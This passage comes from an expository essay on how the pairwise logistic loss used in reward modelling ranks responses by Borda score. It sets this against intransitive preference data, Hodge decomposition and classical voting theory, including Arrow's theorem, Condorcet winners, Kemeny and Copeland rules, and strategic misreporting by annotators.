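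Lee and Chen also report that 70% of the possible triples of StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity according to their fitted model. Their condition requires every player to have a better chance against the weaker of two opponents. A triple can fail it while still having a clear order, so the 70% is not a rate of majority cycles. In the earlier example where A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C is the weaker opponent but A does no better against C than against B. The count also includes violations of any size. If the odds for each pair were independent of the others, 75% of triples would fail the condition. The gain in predictive accuracy is stronger evidence of intransitivity than the 70% figure, and it applies to contests of skill, which have no annotator.

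### Human comparisons of language models

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The full dataset had 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Xing excluded ties (31% of comparisons) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

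Xing found the set of rewards that came closest to the log-odds of all 74 pairs. The remainder, which no rewards can fit, made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. Some remainder would appear by chance even if the Bradley–Terry model were correct. To find out how much, Xing fitted that model and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets with the same number of votes on each pair. The average remainder in the simulations was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them had a remainder of 4.2% or more.

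This is evidence against an exact Bradley–Terry model, but the misfit is small. After correcting for sampling noise, Xing estimates that the best single set of rewards loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison. The loss on Condorcet's symmetric cycle is about 60 times as large. The result also depends on how ties are treated, since the p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model.

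Xing proposes that limited attention causes the misfit. Some differences between answers are easy to notice and others take effort to check, so a vote can understate a large difference in quality. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where checking is hard, and absent for mathematics, but there were too few votes to test this properly. Xing acknowledges that pooling is another possible cause, because the votes combine many people and many prompts, and one model may be better at code while another is better at fiction.

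Neither Xing's analysis nor Dong and colleagues' work on human judgements of chatbot answers counts majority cycles among responses to the same prompt. Dong and colleagues report only how badly a single reward fits. Counting cycles directly would take many labels, because detecting a majority of about 55% takes 270 labels per pair. Four responses make six pairs, so one prompt would need 1,620 labels.

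### AI judges

Models are much cheaper to question than people, so their cycles have been measured more often. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, define the Cycle Incidence Rate as the percentage of prompts on which a judge's verdicts contain at least one cycle. They gave judges four responses to each prompt in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and asked for a verdict on each of the six pairs. The rate was 5.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would have an expected rate of 62.5%, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts are consistent with a ranking.

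*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often judges formed a loop among three long answers to the same question. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are not directly comparable with the Cycle Incidence Rate, which uses four responses. Four responses contain four triples, so a judge has more chances to form a loop.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to random error, a conclusion that follows from their assumptions about noise. They also trained a model after removing verdicts that conflicted with an approximately best single ranking. It scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, while a model trained on Elo ratings scored 52.0. Each score was uncertain by about 1.1 points, so the comparison is weak evidence that the removed verdicts were errors.

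Repeating a question can separate random error from a stable pattern. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models many times to compare every pair of items in sets of 50, using four wordings of each question and presenting each pair in both orders. Two tasks had correct answers. In these, the models chose which city has more people or which isotope has the longer half-life. In the others, they chose which joke is funnier or which person a runaway car should hit.

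Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the more frequent of those two wins. Like Lee and Chen's condition, it can fail without a majority cycle. The violations were larger than sampling noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. They were significant in every combination when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, so variation in wording and order can't fully explain them.

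Some of the violations were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may come from several consistent rankings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people. When Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, several rankings often predicted the answers better than one. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a single ranking, so a mixture does not explain the violations there.

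## Which ranking does the loss return when it cannot fit the data?

Training on the pairwise logistic loss gives each response one reward, and so produces one ranking, even when no rewards fit the pooled judgements. Under idealised conditions, it ranks the responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win probability against the responses it is compared with. For the lopsided example population, the ranking is B, A, C, although a majority prefers A to B and another majority prefers C to A.

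The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed a voting rule based on points. Each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so with three options the points are 2, 1 and 0. In the example population, 45% rank B first, 40% rank it second and 15% rank it last. B therefore averages 0.45 × 2 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.3 points out of a possible 2. Dividing by 2 gives 0.65, which is B's average win probability against A and C.

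### The theorem and its proof

Fix a prompt and a finite set of responses. Suppose that the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from one distribution, which gives response z the probability w(z), and that the data reveal the exact win probabilities. Suppose also that every response can have any reward, whatever the others have. Define

Borda(y) = Σ_z w(z) P(y ≻ z),

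where a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie. The theorem states that if the loss has a finite minimum r, then r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′).

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. For a pair with win probability p and reward gap d, the loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p. In other words, the slope is the predicted win probability minus the actual one. Raising r(y) widens the gap between y and every opponent at once, so

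∂L/∂r(y) = w(y) Σ_z w(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At a minimum this derivative is zero for every response, which means that

Σ_z w(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ_z w(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side is the average win probability that the model predicts for y. Individual predictions may be wrong, but the errors for each response must average to zero.

Let f(t) = Σ_z w(z) σ(t − r(z)), the predicted average for a response with reward t. Every response faces the same opponents with the same frequencies, so f is the same function for all of them. It is also strictly increasing, because σ is. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every y, one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

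When every pair is equally common, rearranging the loss shows how little of the data it uses. Write W(y) for the sum of y's win probabilities against the other responses. The loss summed over all pairs is

Σ_pairs log(exp r(y) + exp r(z)) − Σ_y r(y) W(y).

The loss depends on the win probabilities only through the totals W(y), so two populations with the same totals have the same loss for every set of rewards. If the win probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A in the example population each fall by 0.10, to 0.45, 0.75 and 0.45, the totals stay the same, because each response loses 0.10 against one opponent and gains 0.10 against the other. But the preferences are no longer cyclic, since majorities now prefer B to both A and C, and A to C. Training with this loss therefore cannot distinguish the two populations, however much data is used.

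This is also why the model makes a loop of three results exactly as likely as its reverse, which gives each player the same number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues credit Bühlmann and Huber (1963) with the converse, that a model of this kind in which win totals contain all the information about strength must be the Bradley–Terry model.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes that all responses face the same opponents, since otherwise a response could raise its average by facing weak ones. It also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently, which may not be true of a network that computes rewards from shared features. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the same equivalence for a finite set of votes, as long as every pair has the same number of votes. The ranking then follows the Borda scores in the sample, which may differ from those in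 the population.

One half of the proof, the matching of average wins, depends on the particular shape of the logistic curve. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal distribution's curve, and its likelihood weights errors differently across pairs, so the averages need not match. Hamilton and colleagues note that this model and the logistic one usually give very similar fits in practice, but the Borda theorem is exact only for the logistic model.

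The last step requires only that the curve always rises. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) studies a version whose curve can be flat in places, so two items with different rewards can have the same predicted wins. It recommends ranking items by their summed predicted win probabilities instead of their rewards.

The loss may also have no minimum at finite rewards, because unanimous choices can push rewards apart without limit. Lester Ford's general condition for a minimum, published in 1957, is that however the responses are divided into two groups, each group contains a response that somebody prefers to one in the other group. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses graph theory to analyse datasets that don't meet this condition.

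Adding a penalty for large rewards solves this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues add (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss, with λ > 0, and prove that the penalised loss always has exactly one minimum. When every pair is equally common, the rewards at that minimum still rank the responses by Borda score for any λ. However, the penalty pulls the rewards towards zero, so the predicted average wins no longer equal the actual ones.

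### From chess to fine-tuning

The theorem is much older than its use in language models. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo had already set predicted wins equal to actual wins, and Bradley and Terry and then Ford found the same equation independently. These earlier authors assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Under that assumption there is a true order of strength, and the Borda scores merely agree with it.

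Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), who apply Zermelo's method to votes, also credit him with proving that, when every pair has met equally often, the fitted strengths put the players in the same order as their average scores. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) made the connection with Borda's rule explicit, and Halpern and colleagues regard its statement as the closest to the modern one.

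Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to fine-tuning. Their win probabilities come from a population whose members differ in ways the reward model cannot observe, so there may be no true order for the fit to recover. The theorem then describes how training settles disagreements among them. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) say more bluntly that reinforcement learning from human feedback "implements Borda".

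### The fit to the example population

Suppose that each pair among A, B and C is equally common. The Borda scores are 0.65 for B, 0.50 for A and 0.35 for C. They are evenly spaced around one half, so the rewards are evenly spaced too, and setting r(A) to zero gives r(B) = t and r(C) = −t for some t. B's predicted wins must match its actual ones:

σ(t) + σ(2t) = 0.45 + 0.85 = 1.30.

The solution is t ≈ 0.417, so the rewards are about 0.417 for B, 0 for A and −0.417 for C.

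| Comparison | Actual win probability | Predicted | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.397 | 0.153 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.697 | 0.153 |
| C over A | 0.55 | 0.397 | 0.153 |

The model reverses two of the three majorities. It predicts that 60% prefer B to A, when 55% prefer A to B, and that most prefer A to C, when most prefer C to A. The ranking A, B, C would have reversed only the majority for C over A.

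B comes first because Borda scores depend on the size of a majority as well as its direction. B loses narrowly to A but beats C by 85% to 15%, and the large win outweighs the small loss. Only the smallest group, with 5% of the members, holds the resulting order of B, A, C, while 40% rank the responses A, B, C. On average, members agree with B, A, C on 1.75 of the three pairs and with A, B, C on 1.85.

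Equal rewards would give an average loss of 0.693 nats per comparison. The best-fitting rewards lower it to 0.652, while a model that predicted each pair separately could reach 0.600. The rewards therefore achieve only about 44% of the possible improvement.

Policy training then uses this ranking. Halpern and colleagues point out that the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that rises with its Borda score. If the reference model gives A, B and C a third each and β is 0.1, the trained model gives B about 98% of the time. If the reference model strongly favoured A, A could still be the most likely response after training, because the final probability also depends on the starting one.

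The options in Condorcet's symmetric cycle have equal Borda scores, so in theory they get equal rewards. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect that in practice the randomness of training would give one option a slightly higher reward, and that the policy would then favour it for no good reason.

### The part that circulates

The errors in the table are equal in size because each response's errors must cancel. If the model underestimates A against B by 0.153, it must overestimate A against C by the same amount, and so on around the cycle. The loss therefore discards a constant flow around the cycle.

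*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) makes this idea precise for least squares. It treats the comparisons as flows along the links of a network and splits them into two parts. In the ranking part, each flow is the difference between two items' scores. In the circulating part, the flow into each item equals the flow out of it, so this part favours no item overall. The title refers to Hodge theory, a branch of geometry that splits flows on curved surfaces in a similar way.

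The majority margin for a pair is the share preferring the first response minus the share preferring the second. A least-squares fit to these margins that counts every pair equally gives each response a score equal to the sum of its margins divided by the number of responses. In the example, B scores 0.20, A scores 0 and C scores −0.20.

| Comparison | Majority margin | Ranking part | Circulating part |
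|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C over A | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their pair-by-pair products sum to zero. Their squared sizes therefore add up to that of the original margins, 0.24 + 0.27 = 0.51, and the circulating part makes up 53% of the total. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the circulating part with any ranking, to show how far the ranking can be trusted. They also separate loops of three from longer loops that contain no inconsistent triple. These longer loops can exist only when some pairs are missing. If most of the inconsistency is in the triples, the order of items ranked close together may mean little while the order of items far apart is still sound.

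With complete, equally weighted data, these least-squares scores increase linearly with the Borda scores, so they give the same ranking as the logistic loss. The split carries over to the logistic loss only in part. That loss also leaves a circulating error in the win probabilities, as the earlier table shows, but its predictions pass through the logistic curve, so they are not differences of scores on the probability scale. The predicted and circulating parts are therefore not orthogonal, and their sums of squares do not add to the total.

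Applying least squares to log-odds instead of win probabilities can change the ranking. Jiang and colleagues list log-odds as another possible input and associate it with the Bradley–Terry model, but least squares on log-odds is not the same as minimizing the logistic loss. Suppose that 60% prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C and 99% prefer B to C. The Borda scores are 0.70 for A and 0.695 for B, so the logistic loss ranks A first. Least squares on log-odds ranks B first, because the log-odds of 99% are more than three times those of 80%. The loop sum of the log-odds shows whether a single reward can fit the data, but the circulation that has no effect on the logistic fit is in the win probabilities.

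The mathematician Donald Saari uses a similar split to defend Borda's rule. Saari argues that equal groups holding Condorcet's three rankings treat the options symmetrically, so their votes tie and should cancel out. In the example population, we can remove 15% of the population from each of the groups ranking A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. That leaves 55% of the population, made up of 25% who rank A, B, C, 25% who rank B, C, A and 5% who rank B, A, C. Majorities of those remaining prefer B to A, A to C and B to C, which gives the Borda ranking of B, A, C. Yao, in *Applied Hodge Theory*, presents Saari's decomposition alongside the method of Jiang and colleagues, which he calls a generalized Borda count.

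One can dispute whether the cancelled groups amount to a tie. Two thirds of the people removed prefer A to B, and someone choosing only between A and B may see no reason to ignore them. Saari's argument treats the three options as a set, and it is persuasive only if the choice between A and B should depend on how people rank C.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies this kind of decomposition to language models. It splits a preference function into a transitive part and a cyclic part that averages to zero for each response, and it models both instead of discarding the cyclic one.

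### Borda scores and average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show when the reward fails to measure how much good a response does on average. In their model, a response y has utility u(y, z), where z is the hidden context, such as which annotator is judging. An annotator chooses the response with the higher utility.

Their example of a college-admissions chatbot shows the difference. Suppose 80% of the users come from high-income families and lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But only 20% of users prefer the response that mentions it, so that response's reward is 1.39 lower than the other's. If the poorer students gained 2,000 units instead of 20, all users would still make the same choices, so the rewards would not change.

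For responses drawn uniformly, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that

Borda(y) = E_z[F_z(u(y, z))],

where F_z(v) is the share of responses whose utility in context z is below v, with ties counting half. The Borda score thus replaces each utility with its percentile among that person's own utilities, and then averages. With only two responses, everyone's percentile moves by the same amount between the worse and the better one, so the 80% outweigh the 20% whatever is at stake. With many responses, percentiles still compress the extremes. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be a safeguard too, since a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging utilities also presupposes a common scale on which to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

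In the Pell Grant case, a majority disagreed with average utility, but the loss can also depart from the average-utility ranking when every majority agrees with it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. The first has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, the second has 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and the third has 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities prefer the responses in that order. Yet their average win probabilities against the other two are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.25, so the loss ranks the second response first.

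The two orders do agree if hidden context affects every response in the same way. More precisely, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each response's deviations from its average utility are independent and follow the same distribution, with a mild condition on its shape. Random lapses of attention might come close to meeting this assumption, but differences in income do not, because they matter far more for a response about the Pell Grant than for one about essay deadlines.

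No algorithm can recover average utility from the choices alone. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. The second response is better on average, with a mean of 1. If its values were 1 and −3 instead, its mean would be −1 and it would be the worse response, but the population would still split evenly. A method that uses only the choices must rank the two responses the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

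Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model on synthetic choices among options numbered from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 always has utility a, while one above 0.8 has utility 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin flip, so every option's average utility is a. But the Borda score falls from 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 just above it. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

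Their experiment with real responses used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that a prompt would not indicate which standard applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for Borda scoring, because many other ways of pooling the two standards would also give a rate between 4% and 52%.

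As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. They then ranked responses by a very low percentile of the distribution, so that a response scores badly if it is very bad by either standard. This cut the rate of harmful choices from 25% to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68% to 66%.

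## How does voting theory judge this ranking?

When every pair is equally common and every response can have any reward, the logistic loss ranks responses by Borda score. Under those conditions, more than two centuries of argument about Borda's rule also apply to the loss. Much of that argument is about which properties a voting rule should have and which of them a single rule can have at once.

### Arrow's theorem

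The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that several modest requirements conflict. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five conditions on a rule that combines individual rankings:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the rule always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
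- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose every preference the rule adopts, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

The logistic loss meets the first four conditions, so it must fail independence. It works for any combination of rankings, provided that a small penalty on large rewards keeps them finite when choices are unanimous. It returns numbers, which always form a ranking. It is Pareto optimal when rewards are unrestricted, and it counts everyone's choices equally, so nobody is a dictator.

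In the example population, 55% prefer A to B, and the loss puts A ahead by 0.20 when only those two are compared. When comparisons with C are included, the loss puts B ahead of A by 0.42, although the same 55% still prefer A to B.

Strictly, Arrow's condition keeps the set of options fixed and compares two populations. Suppose the 40% who rank the responses B, C, A come to rank them B, A, C instead. Nobody's preference between A and B changes, but A now beats C with probability 0.85 instead of 0.45, which raises A's Borda score from 0.50 to 0.70. B's score stays at 0.65, so A overtakes B only because some people changed their minds about whether A or C is better.

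Majority voting satisfies independence because it decides each pair separately from the other options, but it can produce a cycle. A developer who wants one reward per response can't accept a cycle. Changing the loss won't avoid the conflict, because any method that combines individual rankings into one, respects unanimity and has no dictator must violate independence for some population.

A rule that can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives need not do so for the population at hand. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that classical results like Arrow's theorem usually concern the worst case and ignore which preferences are likely. Arrow's theorem does not show how often independence fails in real preference data, or that all rules fail it equally badly.

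The theorem also assumes that people submit rankings. If they grade each option on a shared scale instead, ranking the options by median grade meets suitably adapted versions of all five conditions. This works only if the grades mean much the same to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2016 result by Michael Morreau that a theorem closely related to Arrow's holds when people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. Pairwise choices contain no grades, so fitting them with the logistic loss can't avoid the theorem this way.

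### A Condorcet winner in second place

The loss can fail independence even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's first choice and beats both red and green by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. Red beats green by 5 to 0.

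| Colour | Votes won across its two contests | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 6 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Green | 2 | 0.20 | 0 |

The fitted model puts red first and predicts that 58% prefer red to blue, but 60% actually prefer blue. Policy training would then enlarge the error. If the reference model gave the three colours equal probability and β were 0.1, the trained model would answer "red" about 21 times as often as "blue".

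Rewards of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green would have matched every majority. The loss therefore fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires that when the majority verdicts form a ranking, the rule returns it. Green causes this failure even though it is a weak option, with everyone preferring red to it, because the five votes that red wins against green outweigh red's narrow loss to blue.

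Changing the number of points for each position would not solve the problem. Endriss (2017), in *Voting Rules*, gives an example with seven voters. Three rank the options A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; one ranks them B, A, C; and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats both B and C by 4 to 3. But A and B have three first places each, and B has three second places to A's two, so B wins under any points system in which a first place is worth more than a second and a second more than a third.

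### What the Borda ranking guarantees

Borda's rule respects unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone has a consistent ranking and prefers y to y′. Anyone who prefers y′ to some third response z must also prefer y to z, so y does at least as well as y′ against every other response. It also beats y′ directly, so its Borda score is higher. As Halpern and colleagues note, unrestricted Bradley–Terry training inherits this guarantee, though the guarantee can fail when a model computes rewards from limited features.

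A Condorcet winner can never come last. It beats every other response with probability above one half, so its Borda score is above one half, the average for all responses. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser, which loses to every other response by majority, can never come first.

Some popular rules lack even this protection. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 people vote on three candidates, and eight of them rank A first. The other thirteen rank A last, with seven putting B first and six putting C first. Plurality rule, which counts only first places, elects A, although A loses to both B and C by 13 to 8.

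Baldwin's method uses the guarantee to find the Condorcet winner. It drops the option with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores among the rest and repeats. A Condorcet winner never has the lowest score, so it survives every round. With the five people above, the method drops green and then elects blue by 3 to 2.

### The case for Borda

In 1974 the economist H. Peyton Young proved that Borda's rule is the only rule for choosing winners that meets four conditions. It treats all options alike, it chooses a lone voter's favourite, and it declares a tie among all options if voters split evenly on every pair. The fourth condition, consistency, requires that if some options win in both of two separate groups of voters, exactly those options win when the groups vote together.

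Consistency is useful when combining datasets. If two batches of annotators compare the same responses equally often and the loss ranks the same response first in each batch, it also ranks that response first in the merged data, because the merged Borda scores are averages of the separate ones. Young later showed that consistent rules that treat all voters equally and all options equally award points by position. Endriss's example shows that such rules can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. A developer who wants to treat all annotators equally and all responses equally therefore has to choose between consistency across batches and always electing the Condorcet winner when there is one.

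Saari argues that equal groups holding Condorcet's three rankings should cancel out. This argument depends on the same condition. Removing one person with each of those rankings from Endriss's seven voters leaves four. They split 2 to 2 between A and B, but prefer B to C by 4 to 0 and A to C by only 3 to 1. A's majority over B came entirely from the three people removed. Saari (1999) concludes that the Condorcet winner is "seriously flawed" as a standard.

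Any even-handed rule must declare a tie among those three people alone. Consistency also requires that adding a tied group to other voters change nothing, which does not follow from the tie itself.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, defends Borda by weakening Arrow's independence condition instead. Maskin argues that Arrow's version is too strict because it stops a rule from considering how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose we know nothing in advance that distinguishes three options, x, y and z. If someone ranks z between x and y, we should expect a larger gap in value between x and y than if z came above or below both, so the position of z is evidence of how strongly that person prefers one to the other.

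Maskin's condition accordingly fixes the order of two options only if two things stay the same for every person, namely which of the two they prefer and how many other options they place between them. Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only continuous rule that meets this condition together with five others:

- it accepts all combinations of rankings;
- it treats people alike;
- it treats options alike;
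- moving an option up in someone's ranking never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour;
- if several groups produce the same ranking without ties, the option at its top stays on top when the groups combine.

Nearly every standard voting method meets those five conditions, so it is mainly the weakened independence condition that distinguishes Borda. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finitely many voters by adding the condition that small changes in preferences should not affect the outcome too much.

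In the example population, the 40% who rank the responses B, C, A put C between B and A, so each of them counts for two points in B's favor. The 5% who rank them B, A, C count for one point each. The 55% who prefer A to B all put the two next to each other, so they also count for one point each. B gets 0.40 × 2 + 0.05 = 0.85 points and A gets 0.55. Maskin would say that when the 40% moved C to the bottom in the earlier example, they gave us a reason to think they preferred B to A less strongly than before.

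Inferring the strength of a preference from the options ranked in between is less convincing when a language model generates those options. If C is a paraphrase of B, an annotator who ranks the responses B, C, A tells us almost nothing about how strongly they prefer B to A. Maskin's assumption suits someone who chooses a rule before knowing the options, but a developer can see the responses and can often tell that two are nearly the same.

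A more practical defence is that Borda's rule favours compromise. In the example with five people, red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as choosing a response that no group strongly objects to over one that a narrower majority supports. The developer of a chatbot that must give one answer to a divided public may want this.

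### The case against Borda

The same tendency can favour bland responses. Suppose there are ten responses and everyone ranks the same cautious one second. It beats eight of the other nine in every ranking, so its Borda score is 0.89. A more distinctive response that 80% of people rank first and 20% rank last scores 0.80. The loss puts the cautious response first, although 80% of people prefer the distinctive one. This may be the right result if the other 20% object because the distinctive response would harm them, but the rankings would be the same if they merely disliked its style.

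Condorcet's case for the majority winner is simpler. In the example with five people, if a chatbot answers red, three of them would have preferred the same other answer, whereas no majority would have preferred any single alternative to blue.

Borda's supporters reply that this ignores the size of the victories. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 21 people rank four candidates. C beats every rival, but beats B by only 11 to 10. B beats D by 21 to 0, while C beats D by only 14 to 7. Borda's rule elects B, with 44 points to C's 38. According to the encyclopedia, the debate is not settled. The political scientist Steven Brams is among those who defend Condorcet winners, and the philosopher Michael Dummett is among those who defend Borda winners.

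D's presence decides that election, because without D, C would lead B by 24 to 23. Yet everyone ranks D below B, so D has no plausible claim to win. A defender can answer, following Maskin, that seven of the ten people who prefer B to C put D between them, while nobody who prefers C to B does. That pattern could be real evidence of how strongly voters prefer B to C or an accident of who stood for election, depending on where D came from.

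This seems to me the most serious objection to using the Borda ranking for language models. An election has a fixed, public ballot, and there is some reason to treat every candidate on it as relevant. In a preference dataset, a response is compared with whatever the developer's models happened to generate. A user who receives one answer has no obvious reason to care how it would compare with bad answers that the finished chatbot would never give.

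However, Condorcet's argument gives no guidance when there is no Condorcet winner, and the example population does not have one.

### What Kemeny's and Copeland's rules return

Several voting rules return the ranking given by pairwise majorities when there is one, but differ in how they handle cycles. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that disagrees with people's own rankings on the fewest pairs in total. Copeland's rule ranks each option by how many others it beats by majority, regardless of the margins.

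On a cycle of three, Kemeny's rule reverses the smallest majority and keeps the other two. In the example population, two majorities are tied for smallest, with 55% preferring A to B and 55% preferring C to A. Reversing the preference for C over A gives the ranking A, B, C, while reversing the preference for A over B gives B, C, A. These rankings tie under Kemeny's rule because people disagree with each on an average of 1.15 of the three pairs. Under Copeland's rule, A, B and C tie because each beats one of the other two.

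| Rule | Five people choosing a colour | Example population | Condorcet's three equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (Borda) | red, blue, green | B, A, C | three-way tie |
| Kemeny | blue, red, green | tie between A, B, C and B, C, A | tie between A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B |
| Copeland | blue, red, green | three-way tie | three-way tie |

When two majorities are nearly equal, a small change in either can change Kemeny's ranking. If the majority for A over B grew to 56%, the rule would return A, B, C. If the majority for C over A grew to 56% instead, it would return B, C, A, and A would drop from first to last. Copeland's rule avoids that sensitivity by ignoring margins, but it therefore cannot rank the members of a three-way cycle. Halpern and colleagues note that training on majority-vote labels instead of individual choices produces Copeland's ranking.

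Kemeny's and Copeland's rules must also violate independence, by Arrow's theorem, but they do so in fewer cases than Borda's. If the majorities have no ties or cycles before or after a change of opinion about C, both rules follow the majority on every pair, so the change cannot reverse the order of A and B. Under Borda's rule, such a change can reverse the order, as the colour example shows. If the two people who rank green second moved it to last, the majorities would still form the ranking blue, red, green, but blue would score 0.80 and red 0.70, so blue would overtake red and come first.

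Kemeny's rule has a statistical justification similar to the Bradley–Terry model's. Young showed in 1988 that it finds the most likely true ranking if every pairwise judgement is correct with the same probability, above one half. Bradley–Terry instead assumes that judgements are wrong more often when the responses are similar in quality, which is often more realistic. Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute. Nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings, and no known method quickly finds the best ranking for every large set of responses.

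### Can annotators gain by misreporting?

All these comparisons assume that people report their preferences honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently studied rules that choose a single winner from voters' rankings. They proved that if at least three options can win, some voter can get a better result by misreporting in some situations, unless the rule always elects one particular voter's favourite.

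The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem for Borda's rule with three voters and four candidates. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. A first place earns four points and a last place earns one, so B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, even though two of the three voters rank B first. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he intended his scheme for honest people.

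Pairwise comparisons allow the same tactic. Suppose each of the five people choosing a colour judges every pair. If one of blue's three supporters falsely claims to prefer green to red, red loses a win and ties with blue on six. If two of them do it, blue comes first, even though they judged every pair that includes blue honestly. Here the lie helps the Condorcet winner, whereas the voter in the encyclopedia's example defeats one.

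Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may therefore have a reason to misreport. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage this could do. They assume that each annotator wants the final policy to suit their own reward function and can label as if they had a different one. One existing method estimates each annotator's reward separately and maximises a cautious estimate of the average. They construct a case in which a single annotator makes this method's result almost as bad as possible by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

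The pooled logistic loss leaves less room for exaggeration, because each choice counts once. An annotator who supplies one fortieth of the labels on every pair can change a win probability by at most 2.5 percentage points and the gap between two Borda scores by at most 5, which is too little to reverse B's 15-point lead over A in the example population. But many datasets have only one label per pair, so a single annotator decides the recorded outcome, although the reward model also learns from other people's judgements of similar responses.

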